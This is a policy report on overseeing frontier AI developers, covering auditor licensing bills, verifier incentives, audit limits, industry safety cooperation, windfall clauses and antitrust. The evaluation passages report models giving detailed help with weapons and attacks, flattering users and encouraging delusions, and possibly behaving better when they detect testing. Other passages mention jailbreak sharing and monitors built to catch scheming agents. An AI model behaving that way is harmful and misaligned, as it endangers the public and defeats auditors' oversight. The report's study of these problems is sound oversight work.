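Fathom now favours both mandatory oversight and voluntary certification. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that catastrophic risks are too serious for oversight to be optional, and that voluntary certification suits ordinary harm to people and property.

### Bills and laws

American lawmakers usually call the private overseers independent verification organizations, or IVOs. By early December 2026, Connecticut was the only state to have enacted a program for them.

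| Measure | Is taking part compulsory? | What IVOs would do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, Congress | Yes, for the largest developers | Assess how a developer manages catastrophic risk and report to federal officials | Introduced in July 2026, now under revision |
| MONITOR Act, Congress | Yes | Evaluate models that need federal approval before release | New bill, not passed |
| SB 813, California | No | Certify developers, which would gain a shield from tort liability | Failed in the 2026 session |
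| Connecticut pilot | No | Certify companies, which helps them in court without fully shielding them | Enacted in 2026, with up to five IVOs |
| Virginia study | Not applicable | None yet | A state commission is to study the model |

Connecticut's governor signed the pilot as part of a broad AI law, although a technology trade group had asked for a veto.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, comes closest to Hadfield and Clark's design. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), published by Trahan's office, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license and oversee the IVOs, and would have 180 days to write the rules for doing so. Fathom (2026) praised the bill for holding developers and verifiers to one public standard, the "adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk". If the government's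 rules don't define "adequate", the IVOs will have to, and the democratic deficit will return.

The new office also looks fragile. A post on the forum LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, criticizes the July bill for creating it in a single line of the definitions. Hadfield and Clark would worry about this too, since they partly blame the Boeing 737 MAX disasters on underfunding at the Federal Aviation Administration, which relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own aircraft.

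The July bill would also have stopped states from adding new audit duties. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would let stricter state laws stand, but that the full text had not appeared ten days later. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the revised bill contains no binding federal safety standards. They contrast it with the SAFE AI Act, which would put government evaluators inside the companies instead of using private verifiers.

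Developers have also made proposals. According to Fathom, Anthropic's June 2026 framework calls for licensed evaluators, pooled funding to build up the profession, and safeguards against developers shopping for a lenient evaluator. It would also let government block a model that an outside assessment found too dangerous. OpenAI's plan would let each developer hire its own auditor and give government only an advisory role.

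The arrangement now taking effect looks more like OpenAI's. In September, six companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a one-page accord with the White House, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as voluntary. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies have now agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December to monitor model safety. Neither account suggests that the auditor will need a license.

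### Choosing a lenient overseer

Under nearly all these plans, a developer would choose and pay its own verifier, which is why AI Frontiers favors compulsory insurance instead. A verifier that fails a client's model may lose the client, so it has a financial reason to pass the model. Hadfield and Clark accept that private regulators might help developers cheat. Under their proposal, a regulator would lose its license if the government caught it doing so.

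The threat of losing its license deters a verifier more when it has more clients. Suppose each client is worth $25 million in future profit, and any developer will leave a verifier that fails its model. A verifier with ten clients loses $25 million by honestly failing one of them. If it passes a dangerous model and the government finds out, it loses its license and all $250 million. Honesty therefore pays if the chance of discovery is above 10 percent. With four clients, the chance has to be above 25 percent. With only one client, honesty never pays, because failing that client already loses the full $25 million.

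This is awkward for frontier AI because verifiers would have so few clients. If five verifiers split five developers equally, each would have only one. Hadfield and Clark concede that a competitive market is difficult to sustain when only two or three companies develop a type of AI. Their suggestion that government might watch five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies fits ordinary business uses of AI much better. A verifier could also serve other industries, which would give it more to lose, but even that may not be enough. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited more than 2,000 public companies when it approved Enron's misleading accounts, and it collapsed in 2002. The partners who handled Enron had far more to gain from keeping that one client than the firm as a whole did.

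Credit ratings are the best-documented case of overseers paid by the companies they judge. A rating agency grades how likely a bond is to be repaid, and the bond's seller usually pays for the grade. In 2006, Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day. The official inquiry into the financial crisis found that 83 percent of those securities were later downgraded.

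Moody's could have made honest mistakes about house prices, so the crash alone doesn't prove that the payments were to blame. A change in the 1970s provides a better test. Moody's began charging sellers several years before Standard & Poor's, which charged investors until 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie showed in 2012 that during those years Moody's gave the same bonds higher ratings than Standard & Poor's did. Once Standard & Poor's also charged sellers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

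Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in 2011 that as a third credit rating agency, Fitch, gained market share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings that were worse at predicting default. This counts against a proposal that relies on competition between overseers. Hadfield and Clark reply that the law shielded the rating agencies from liability for their errors and that no government body formally supervised them. Their proposed market would have government supervision, so the history of credit ratings mainly shows how important that supervision is.

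### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence that better rules can fix the problem comes from factories in India. The state of Gujarat required its most polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year, and each plant chose and paid its own. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative with the state's pollution regulator, and published the results in 2013. Their experiment lasted two years and covered 473 plants. For 233 of these, chosen at random, they changed the rules in several ways at once:

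- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent technicians returned to some plants to repeat the auditor's measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke. The repeat measurements showed that 59 percent actually did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit.

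The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at the same time became more truthful only about the plants covered by the new ones, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from hiring more honest people. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, roughly enough to move a mid-ranked plant past 8 percent of the others. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator posed the greatest threat to them. Gujarat adopted random assignment for its audits in 2015.

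The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Its auditors could measure the smoke but chose to lie about it, and a second technician could check a reading within weeks by measuring the same chimney again. An honest auditor of AI systems may still miss a danger, and a second auditor may miss it for the same reason.

### Paying auditors to stay alert

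An honest auditor also needs a reason to work hard. Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han studied this in *Both Eyes Open* (2023) using evolutionary game theory, in which players gradually copy whichever strategy earns the most. In their model, AI firms can be safe, be reckless, or adjust to the quality of their auditor. Auditors can do good work at some expense or poor work cheaply, and the government can't directly tell which.

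Paying auditors a bounty for each reckless firm they catch rewards good auditing only while enough firms are reckless. Suppose good auditing costs 4 and the bounty is 10. If half the firms are reckless, a good auditor earns 5 on average, for a profit of 1. But firms learn to behave when their auditor is good. The good auditor then catches nobody and loses 4, so auditors stop doing good work and firms become reckless again. Bova and colleagues warn that governments could easily adopt payments like these by accident.

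They recommend paying every auditor except those that missed reckless behaviour they should have caught. Suppose the payment is again 10. A good auditor now earns a profit of 6 even when its clients are all behaving. A poor auditor's clients are reckless, and if the government discovers half of these cases, the poor auditor earns only 5 on average. Good work pays as long as

payment × chance of discovery > cost of good auditing.

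With these numbers, the government has to discover more than 40 percent of the cases that auditors miss. Doubling the payment to 20 would lower that threshold to 20 percent, but it would also double what the funder pays for each auditor, including those with nothing to find.

Strong incentives can also slow down firms that are doing little harm. Bova and colleagues build on an earlier race model in which society gains from getting AI sooner. If the chance of disaster is low enough, the gain from speed outweighs the danger, and auditing that makes every firm cautious leaves society worse off. Individual auditors may also be too strict. An auditor that loses 10 for missing a danger and nothing for a false alarm has an incentive to fail a model that is 95 percent likely to be safe. The government could fine auditors for false alarms too, but if a model never reaches the market, its use there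 can't show that the auditor was wrong.

### Comparing the remedies

The earlier example, in which each client was worth $25 million to a verifier, shows how four common remedies would change the incentives of a verifier with four clients.

| Rule | Verifier loses by failing a client | Verifier loses if the government discovers a false pass | Honesty pays if the chance of discovery is above |
|---|---|---|---|
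| Developer chooses and pays | $25 million | $100 million | 25% |
| Pooled fees, but developer still chooses | $25 million | $100 million | 25% |
| Random assignment and pooled fees | Nothing | $100 million | 0% |
| Developer chooses, verifier also owes $100 million in damages | $25 million | $200 million | 12.5% |
| Developer chooses, government rechecks audits | $25 million | $100 million | 25%, but discovery is likelier |

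Pooling developers' fees does little by itself, because a verifier that depends on developers to choose it will still want to please them. Pooling matters more when verifiers are assigned at random, because a developer that paid its verifier directly could still influence it by haggling, paying late or offering extra work. A pool also spreads the cost of oversight across the industry, and developers that need more oversight can be charged more.

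Assigning verifiers to developers at random does the most to keep verifiers honest, but it removes the competition that was supposed to make private regulators inventive. A verifier that receives clients by lottery can't win more of them by developing a cheaper or better test. The government could keep some of the competition by assigning more work to verifiers whose past audits proved most accurate. It would also have to match developers with verifiers that have the right expertise, because a team that tests for biological risks may know little about computer security.

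Politics is another obstacle. In 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 to have a public board assign rating agencies to certain new securities, but the final law only ordered a study, and bond issuers still choose their rating agencies. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that the White House was considering a single AI watchdog modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises American stockbrokers and is funded by their fees. A single body would be a simpler way to end shopping, because developers couldn't leave it for a softer one, but they might try to influence it, and it would have no rival to expose its mistakes.

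**Liability for verifiers.** Liability gives a verifier more to lose, but a small testing firm would be as unable to pay large damages as a small developer. It might also refuse the work. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 exposed rating agencies to lawsuits over ratings printed in bond documents, and the agencies promptly forbade sellers to print them. Other rules required ratings in the documents for bonds backed by loans, so sales of new loan-backed bonds stalled within days, and the Securities and Exchange Commission waived the requirement.

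**Rechecks.** A second audit makes a false pass more likely to be discovered, and it is the only remedy here that also catches honest mistakes. In the example, the government would need to discover more than one false pass in four. If its second audits caught half of the false passes they checked, it would have to recheck more than half of all audits. With random assignment, it could recheck far fewer. The second team needs the same access to the developer's secrets as the first, which adds to the risk of leaks, and the government has to pay for people skilled enough to find what the first team missed. Hadfield and Clark admit that their market would reduce but not remove the government's need for such people.

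### What an audit can establish

Even a capable and independent auditor can draw only limited conclusions from tests. Suppose it gives a model 1,000 dangerous requests and the model refuses them all. The auditor can then be 95 percent confident that the model would comply with fewer than about 3 in 1,000 requests of the same kind. If users made a million such requests, as many as 3,000 could still succeed. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below one in a million, the auditor would need about 3 million tests without a failure.

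That calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. According to OpenAI's guidance on outside evaluations, which Fathom summarizes, a model's abilities depend on the tools, memory and computing budget it is given. A model that passes the tests as a plain chatbot may fail them as an agent with internet access. It may also behave better if it can tell it is being tested.

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to describe how much an audit has shown. An AAL-1 audit examines particular systems for a limited time and relies heavily on information from the developer. The levels above it require progressively deeper access and less trust in the developer, up to AAL-4, which means continuous verification that should be reliable even if the developer is trying to deceive the auditor. Brundage and colleagues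 recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier developers and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced ones. The highest levels need methods that researchers have yet to develop.

The scale measures confidence in the audit, not the safety of the developer, so a thorough audit could establish that a company's precautions are poor. But the scale would help courts, customers and insurers tell a brief inspection from a deep one, which matters a great deal if a certificate brings legal protection. Connecticut, for instance, could give certificates from higher-level audits more weight in court. The auditors that companies hire to meet the White House's December deadline will have had little time to get beyond the lowest level.

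## Joint safety work and shared gains

Auditors could do more if frontier developers pooled what they know about how their models fail. Companies in other industries share research, tests and accident reports while competing for the same customers. Developers could also agree in advance to share whatever the winner of the race earns. Each would then lose less by falling behind and have less reason to cut corners to win.

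### Paying for research that everyone can use

Suppose three developers can pay for shared safety research, and every dollar spent returns 40 cents to each of them. The group gets back $1.20 for each dollar, but a firm that pays alone gets back 40 cents and loses 60. Each would rather let the others pay, so none of them funds the research.

Matching funds can keep a firm from losing money when it gives to joint safety research. If the firm gets back 40 cents of each dollar spent on the research, it breaks even when the government adds $1.50 to each dollar it gives, because the resulting $2.50 of research returns $1 to the firm. Any larger match makes giving profitable. The break-even match is 1/*r* − 1, where *r* is the fraction of each dollar the firm gets back, so a firm that got back 80 cents would need a match of only 25 cents. With a $1.50 match, taxpayers would cover $60 million of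 every $100 million of research.

Rivals could also provide the match. If firms B and C each promised to add 75 cents to every dollar firm A gave, A would break even, while B and C would each put in 75 cents and get back $1.

Or the three firms could agree that nobody pays unless everybody does. Each would then put in $1 and get back $1.20. A firm might drop out, hoping to get 80 cents for nothing from the other two's payments. But those two would each be paying $1 to get back 80 cents, so they would stop, and the firm that left would get nothing.

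This threat is weaker in a larger group. Five firms would each put in $1 and get back $2. If one left, the other four would still get $1.60 for their dollar and would probably continue, and the one that left would get $1.60 without paying. A second firm could leave for the same reason. The remaining three would have to stay, because if another left, the last two would lose money. So with five firms, two might never pay, even though the research is worth more to the group than it was with three.

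### Splitting the bill

The firms must also agree on how much each pays. Suppose the budget is $300 million and the research returns $360 million in total. The three firms earn 60, 30 and 10 percent of their combined revenue.

| Share of revenue | Pays under equal shares | Pays by revenue | Gets back if all benefit equally | Gets back if benefits follow revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $100m | $180m | $120m | $216m |
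| 30% | $100m | $90m | $120m | $108m |
| 10% | $100m | $30m | $120m | $36m |

Splitting the cost equally favors large firms, since the largest pays a sixth as much per dollar of revenue as the smallest. If benefits were proportional to revenue, the smallest firm would probably refuse to join, because it would pay $100 million for $36 million in benefits. Charging by revenue keeps small firms in, but it favors firms with low sales, even if their models are highly capable. Under this rule, if the research benefited everyone equally, the largest firm would pay $180 million for $120 million in benefits and might be the one to refuse. Neither rule rewards firms for being careful, and the formulas for Friedman's liability pool have the same weakness.

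### SEMATECH

American chipmakers were losing ground to Japanese rivals in 1987, so fourteen of them, including Intel and IBM, formed a consortium called SEMATECH to pool their research on better ways to make chips. It had about $200 million a year, half of it from the federal government. Members paid 1 percent of their chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A firm with $3 billion in chip sales paid half a percent, while one with $50 million paid 2 percent.

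The members still competed with one another in selling chips. They were reluctant to share production secrets, so SEMATECH soon concentrated on improving the equipment they all bought from suppliers. That avoided the secrecy problem but made free riding easier, because chipmakers outside the consortium could buy the improved equipment too. Two members, LSI Logic and Micron, left in 1992.

In 1996 the economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow compared SEMATECH's members with other American chipmakers and estimated that the consortium had reduced its members' total research spending by about $300 million a year, or 9 percent. The reduction may mean that the firms had stopped paying separately for the same work, which is the explanation Irwin and Klenow favoured. They used it to argue against the subsidy, because firms that save money by sharing research have reason to do it without help. SEMATECH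 continued after it stopped taking federal money in 1996.

Other assessments of the program were more favorable. Albert Link, David Teece and William Finan, also in 1996, used members' own estimates for a sample of projects and found that the benefits exceeded the costs. The General Accounting Office thought SEMATECH had shown that such a consortium could strengthen an industry. American firms also regained the lead in world chip sales in 1993, though a trade agreement with Japan, a Japanese recession and Intel's success in microprocessors all helped. The $300 million estimate also has a weakness, because it rests on a comparison of few firms in which members tended to be larger and older than non-members.

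The result matters for AI because a joint safety program might also reduce developers' total spending on safety. But duplicated work is more useful in safety testing than in chipmaking, where the second firm to solve a problem learns little. A second team that designs its own safety test may find a flaw the first team missed, so some of the duplication is worth paying for.

### Nuclear operators inspect one another

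It is harder for a company to let competitors inspect it than to share research. American nuclear operators have accepted such inspections since 1979, when they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the accident at Three Mile Island. Teams that include staff from other companies visit each plant about every two years and grade it. INPO does not publish the grades, but it tells the industry's chief executives how each plant did, and the operators' mutual insurer uses the grades to help set premiums.

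Nuclear operators accept inspection by their peers because they suffer from one another's accidents. Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. After Three Mile Island, regulators imposed new requirements on every plant, and the public hardly distinguished between good operators and bad ones. Suppose an accident would cost its owner $3 billion and each of 50 other companies $100 million in shutdowns and new rules. The others would together lose $5 billion, more than the owner, and they have no control over the plant unless they can inspect it. Operators also owe retrospective premiums for one another's accidents under the Price-Anderson Act.

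Peer pressure has limits, though. INPO criticized the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the owner's board, and the company's leaders soon left. INPO seems to have had much more influence once the government had shut the plant. Shared inspections also miss serious problems. Acid ate almost all the way through the steel lid of the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and neither INPO nor the government noticed before workers found the hole in 2002.

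Frontier developers share some of this motive, because a disaster at one would probably bring tighter rules for all. But nuclear operators in 1979 mostly had local monopolies and could help a neighbour without losing customers, while AI developers compete for the same customers. If an accident at one developer cost each rival $100 million in new rules but brought each $150 million in new business, the rivals would have no financial reason to prevent it. A shared liability pool like Friedman's could give them one by making them pay part of the damages.

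### The Frontier Model Forum

AI developers' nearest equivalent to INPO is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. Under the criteria on the forum's *Membership* page, a firm must show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release, and must support the forum financially for at least three years. Members' fees fund the forum, and according to its *Our mission* page, their representatives make up its board. It has no inspectors and doesn't grade its members.

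Its main achievement is an agreement to share information, which members signed in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists what it covers:

- flaws in models, including jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards
- threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks

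Recipients may use the information only for safety and security, for instance to improve their tests or defences. This is how the members try to cooperate on safety while competing on products.

The restriction works better for jailbreaks than for dangerous capabilities. A developer told about a new jailbreak can block it without learning much about its rival's products. But if it learns that a rival's model can break into computer networks, it also learns how advanced that rival is, and can't ignore this when planning its next release. In the 2016 race model, such knowledge could make closely matched teams cut back on safety.

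Pooling reports helps developers detect rare problems. Suppose a warning sign appears on average once every five years at each of five developers. In a given year, each developer has an 18 percent chance of seeing it, but there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of the five will.

The Frontier Model Forum warns that firms will withhold information if they fear that sharing it will bring penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. It therefore wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from the reports that the law requires companies to make to the government about serious incidents. It thinks near misses mostly belong in the voluntary channel. That would encourage candour, but it would also suit the forum's members, because the government wouldn't hear about most of their near misses. INPO's reports are also confidential, but government inspectors can read them.

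The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from February 2026, reports that members have exchanged information about security flaws and collections of jailbreaks, and have improved their models as a result. It gives no count of either, so outsiders can't tell how much the members share. Neither SpaceXAI nor any Chinese developer is among the six members, though the forum plans to try sharing with non-members.

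A more visible product of joint work is a common scale for rating cyber jailbreaks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* opened it to public comment until 21 December 2026. The scale scores a jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how broad that capability is, and how easy the jailbreak is to use and to discover. Companies that rate the same flaw differently may waste time fixing minor flaws first, so a shared scale helps them all at little cost. The forum has not yet established whether different assessors would reach similar ratings.

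### The AI Safety Fund

The developers also pool a little money for safety research. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page describes a fund of more than $10 million, started in October 2023 with contributions from the four founding members and philanthropists, including Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn. The fund pays independent researchers to study the risks of frontier models and develop tests for them.

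In December 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced 11 grants worth over $5 million in total, chosen from more than 100 proposals. According to its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, Apollo Research is building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme against their users, and FAR.AI is measuring the gap between models' safeguards and the attacks against them. Earlier funding helped pay for the Virology Capabilities Test, which assesses whether a model could assist with dangerous laboratory work, according to the forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*.

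These look like good choices, because each developer can use a virology test and none would sell more by paying for it alone. But the fund is tiny. SEMATECH spent about twenty times as much every year, and SoftBank's investment in OpenAI, which Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission* puts at $41 billion, was about 4,000 times as large. Developers spend far more than this on their own safety research, so the fund's size shows how little they pool, as the free-riding example would predict.

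The fund has also become less independent. The Meridian Institute, an outside non-profit, ran it until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The forum now manages the money itself, so a board of AI companies oversees grants to people who may criticize those companies. The forum intends to spend the remaining money on narrow, urgent projects.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

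In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and both published the results on 27 August. Each relaxed some of its models' external filters so the other could see how the models themselves behaved.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's half of the exercise. An AI agent held thousands of simulated conversations with the models, and a Claude model scored them, usually without knowing which model it was judging. OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons before it answers, behaved as well as Anthropic's models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 behaved worse. They gave detailed help with making drugs and bombs and with planning terrorist attacks, often after a simple request. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user),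 and some eventually encouraged simulated users who seemed delusional.

OpenAI (2025) found that Anthropic's models were very good at keeping to their original instructions when a user tried to override them, but less resistant to jailbreaks than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to catch models inventing facts, Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the time, while OpenAI's models answered more and got more wrong. Reasoning didn't always improve results, and Claude Opus 4 did worse on tests for scheming when it reasoned first.

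A rival acting as an auditor has expertise that small verifiers lack. It won't lose a client by finding a fault, and may even gain customers. But each company knew that the other was about to publish a report on its models, which gave both a reason to be gentle. They exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings.

The exercise had other limits. Both companies tested only models that were already on sale, so a bad result couldn't delay a release. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time the findings appeared, and used its report to point out that the new model was better. Anthropic couldn't run tests that needed access to a model's private reasoning. OpenAI had designed some of its tests to exploit weaknesses in its own models, which may have made Anthropic's models look stronger. Both companies warned against exact comparisons.

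*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that fear of regulators may explain why the companies kept to public models. Commercial secrecy seems at least as likely a reason, since rivals would most like to see unreleased models. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists deeper forms of cooperation, including shared computing power for safety work and models built jointly for use in tests. Shared computing power would help smaller developers most, and safety teams would be less likely to lose it to a product launch.

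### Sharing the prize

None of this changes what a developer gains by winning, but sharing profits would. In the first example in this report, two careful developers earned 40 each, two fast ones earned 26 each, and a fast firm earned 58 while its careful rival earned 8. Suppose each had agreed to give the other 40 percent of its profit. Two careful firms would swap equal sums and still earn 40 each, while a firm that was fast against a careful rival would earn only 38. A careful firm with a fast rival would earn 28, more than the 26 it would earn by racing. Each firm would therefore do better by being careful, whatever its rival did.

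Firms that share profits with each other have less reason to cut prices or improve their products, so competition authorities would object. Giving part of the profits to the public instead avoids most of that problem.

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI firms promise in advance to donate much of any extremely large profits. Its illustrative donation rates rise with the firm's profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

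| Part of the firm's profit | Share it donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% of gross world product | 0% |
| From 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| From 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a firm makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when the world produces $268 trillion. The firm owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 percent on the next $2.412 trillion and 20 percent on the remaining $2.32 trillion. That comes to $488 billion, or just under 10 percent of its profit.

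The promise costs little when such profits are unlikely. For a firm with a 1 percent chance of earning them, O'Keefe and colleagues put the expected cost in 2019 at about $650 million, although their own figures and 10 percent annual discount rate seem to give nearly $1 billion. Either amount is within the range of a large company's charitable giving. They argue that American law would allow the promise because its expected cost is low, and courts judge a company's decisions by what it could expect at the time. Signing early matters because a firm with a 20 percent chance would have an expected cost twenty times as high, and its shareholders might object.

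Some people would rather tax the profits. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a tax may be better overall, but a firm can sign a clause without waiting for a legislature, and the money could go to people in any country.

### Would the clause slow the race?

The original proposal was mainly about fairness. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack use the 2016 race model to ask whether a windfall clause would also make the race safer. In the earlier example from that model, losing was as bad as a disaster, and a leader 0.3 ahead in capability could keep a safety level of only 0.3.

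Now suppose both have pledged a share *p* of the prize to good causes, and each values a donated dollar at 60 cents. The loser gets some satisfaction from the donations, so losing is no longer as bad as a disaster and the rival competes less fiercely. With a lead of *d*, the winner's safety level becomes

*d*(1 − 0.4*p*) / (1 − *p*),

up to a maximum of 1. The full prize is worth 1 in the results below.

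| Share pledged | Chance of disaster | Winner's average result | Loser's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 0.30 | 0 |
| 10% | 68% | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 52% | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| 80% | 0% | 0.68 | 0.48 |

The winner ends up with more than twice as much if it pledges 80 percent, because it is then sure to receive the prize, even though it keeps a smaller part of it. But the illustrative rates from the original proposal take only about 10 percent of a $5 trillion profit, which is too little to affect the race much, so a clause that most people consider fair could still do almost nothing for safety.

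Firms gain more from the clause when the race is more dangerous. With a lead of only 0.05, the leader would get 0.05 without a clause, but a pledge of about 97 percent would remove the risk and raise that result to 0.61. Bova and colleagues likewise find that firms become more willing to sign as the number of competitors rises.

The clause improves safety only if the firms care where the money goes. If they placed no value on the donations, the loser would be no happier to see a winning rival give the prize away than keep it. Letting all the signatories help choose the causes might therefore do more for safety than raising the rate.

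The clause also takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no firm can stay out and still benefit from a safer race. However, this means a single refusal is enough to stop the plan.

Timing is also a problem. In this model, firms that sign before they know who is ahead have to pledge the entire prize to guarantee safety. The leader will later want to renegotiate, since a smaller pledge would usually be enough. Bova and colleagues think firms would rarely want to leave altogether. But by their formulas, a firm with a lead of 0.7 would get 0.7 without the clause and 0.6 with it, so a strong leader, whose signature matters most, would want to leave.

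### Are such promises credible?

A firm that had earned trillions of dollars could move its profits abroad, spend them on expansion or hire enough lawyers to delay payment for decades. O'Keefe and colleagues think careful drafting could close some loopholes but not stop a firm determined to break its promise. Bova and colleagues also leave enforcement unsolved, and note that the winner might be powerful enough to disrupt the courts.

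OpenAI has already dropped one limit on its investors' gains. When it set up a for-profit company in 2019, it capped Microsoft's return at 100 times its initial investment. According to Mint, investors who put in $6.6 billion in late 2024 could treat the money as debt unless OpenAI moved to a structure without caps. OpenAI agreed on a new structure with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025. The company needed money to compete, so it removed the cap long before any investor came near it.

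The non-profit OpenAI Foundation received about a quarter of the new company's shares. This may be a more reliable way to share gains than a promise about future profits, because the foundation already owns the shares and benefits even if the company is only moderately successful. However, its stake does little to reduce the pressure to race unless OpenAI's rivals value what the foundation does with the money.

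OpenAI made a more direct promise in its 2018 charter. It said it would stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". If OpenAI kept this promise, the leading project could slow down without fear of losing its lead to OpenAI.

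The charter doesn't say who would estimate that chance, or what makes a project safety-conscious. Felstead points out that it contains no measurable criteria. OpenAI would be judging a rival when it had the most to lose by admitting that the rival was ahead. The charter also isn't a contract with any other developer, so a rival that wanted OpenAI's help would have little basis for suing.

The assist clause in OpenAI's charter also offers the company's investors nothing in return for helping a rival. Suppose the prize is worth $1 trillion, and the leader has a 60 percent chance of winning it and the trailing firm 40 percent. If racing brings a 40 percent risk that the winner's system fails and destroys the prize, the trailing firm's expected gain is $240 billion. If it helped the leader instead and this cut the risk to 10 percent, the expected prize would be $900 billion, but the charter doesn't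 entitle the helper to any of it. A promised share of 30 percent, or $270 billion, would make helping worthwhile and still leave the leader with $630 billion, compared with $360 billion from racing. An assist clause would be far more believable if it included a share of the gains, though it would then look even more like the kind of deal that antitrust law restricts.

OpenAI hasn't seemed very willing to step aside. The Indian Express' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* reports that when OpenAI heard in late 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, Altman ordered staff to rush out a competing product, and ChatGPT appeared two weeks later. This didn't break the promise, because a chatbot isn't AGI. By June 2026 the two companies were also racing to sell shares to the public, and new shareholders would have reason to resist giving up the lead.

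The promise may no longer stand, as OpenAI's new principles, published in April, don't mention it (Euronews, 2026). In that document, *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects only that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. But the old charter was still on the company's website in June. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported that in November OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage from its own pause in September as a reason for standards that would also bind its rivals.

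## Agreements to slow down and antitrust law

A developer that pauses alone falls behind, as OpenAI complained after its own pause in September. Developers could avoid this with a pacing agreement, in which they jointly limit how fast they raise AI capabilities. Such an agreement might end a race without a tax, a fine or a subsidy. It might also be illegal, because competition law is meant to stop rivals from agreeing to offer customers less.

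In this report's first example, two racing firms earned 26 each and two careful ones earned 40 each. If the firms sign a contract that makes a fast firm pay a careful one 20, each does better by being careful, whatever its rival does. The fine and the profit-sharing deal described earlier had the same effect. With both careful, each firm earns 14 more than in the race, and outsiders avoid a loss of 60.

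Sellers could use the same contract to end a price war at their customers' expense. A pacing agreement also harms customers somewhat, since they wait longer for better models.

### The per se rule and the rule of reason

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements "in restraint of trade", and American courts judge most agreements among competitors in one of two ways. Under the per se rule, a court condemns an agreement because of its type, without asking whether it had a good purpose or did any harm. The rule covers agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output. Under the rule of reason, the court weighs an agreement's effects on competition, usually in three steps:

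1. The party suing shows that the agreement harms competition.
2. The companies show that it also benefits competition, for instance by making a new product possible.
3. The party suing can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit.

Suppose five developers agree to hold back every new model for three months. Under the per se rule, they lose once the court finds that they made the agreement, while the rule of reason lets them explain why they made it.

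The wording of the agreement affects which rule a court applies. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide for companies, contrasts a joint promise to slow capabilities with a joint promise to fund safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The second is much easier to defend, but the companies would still be racing each other.

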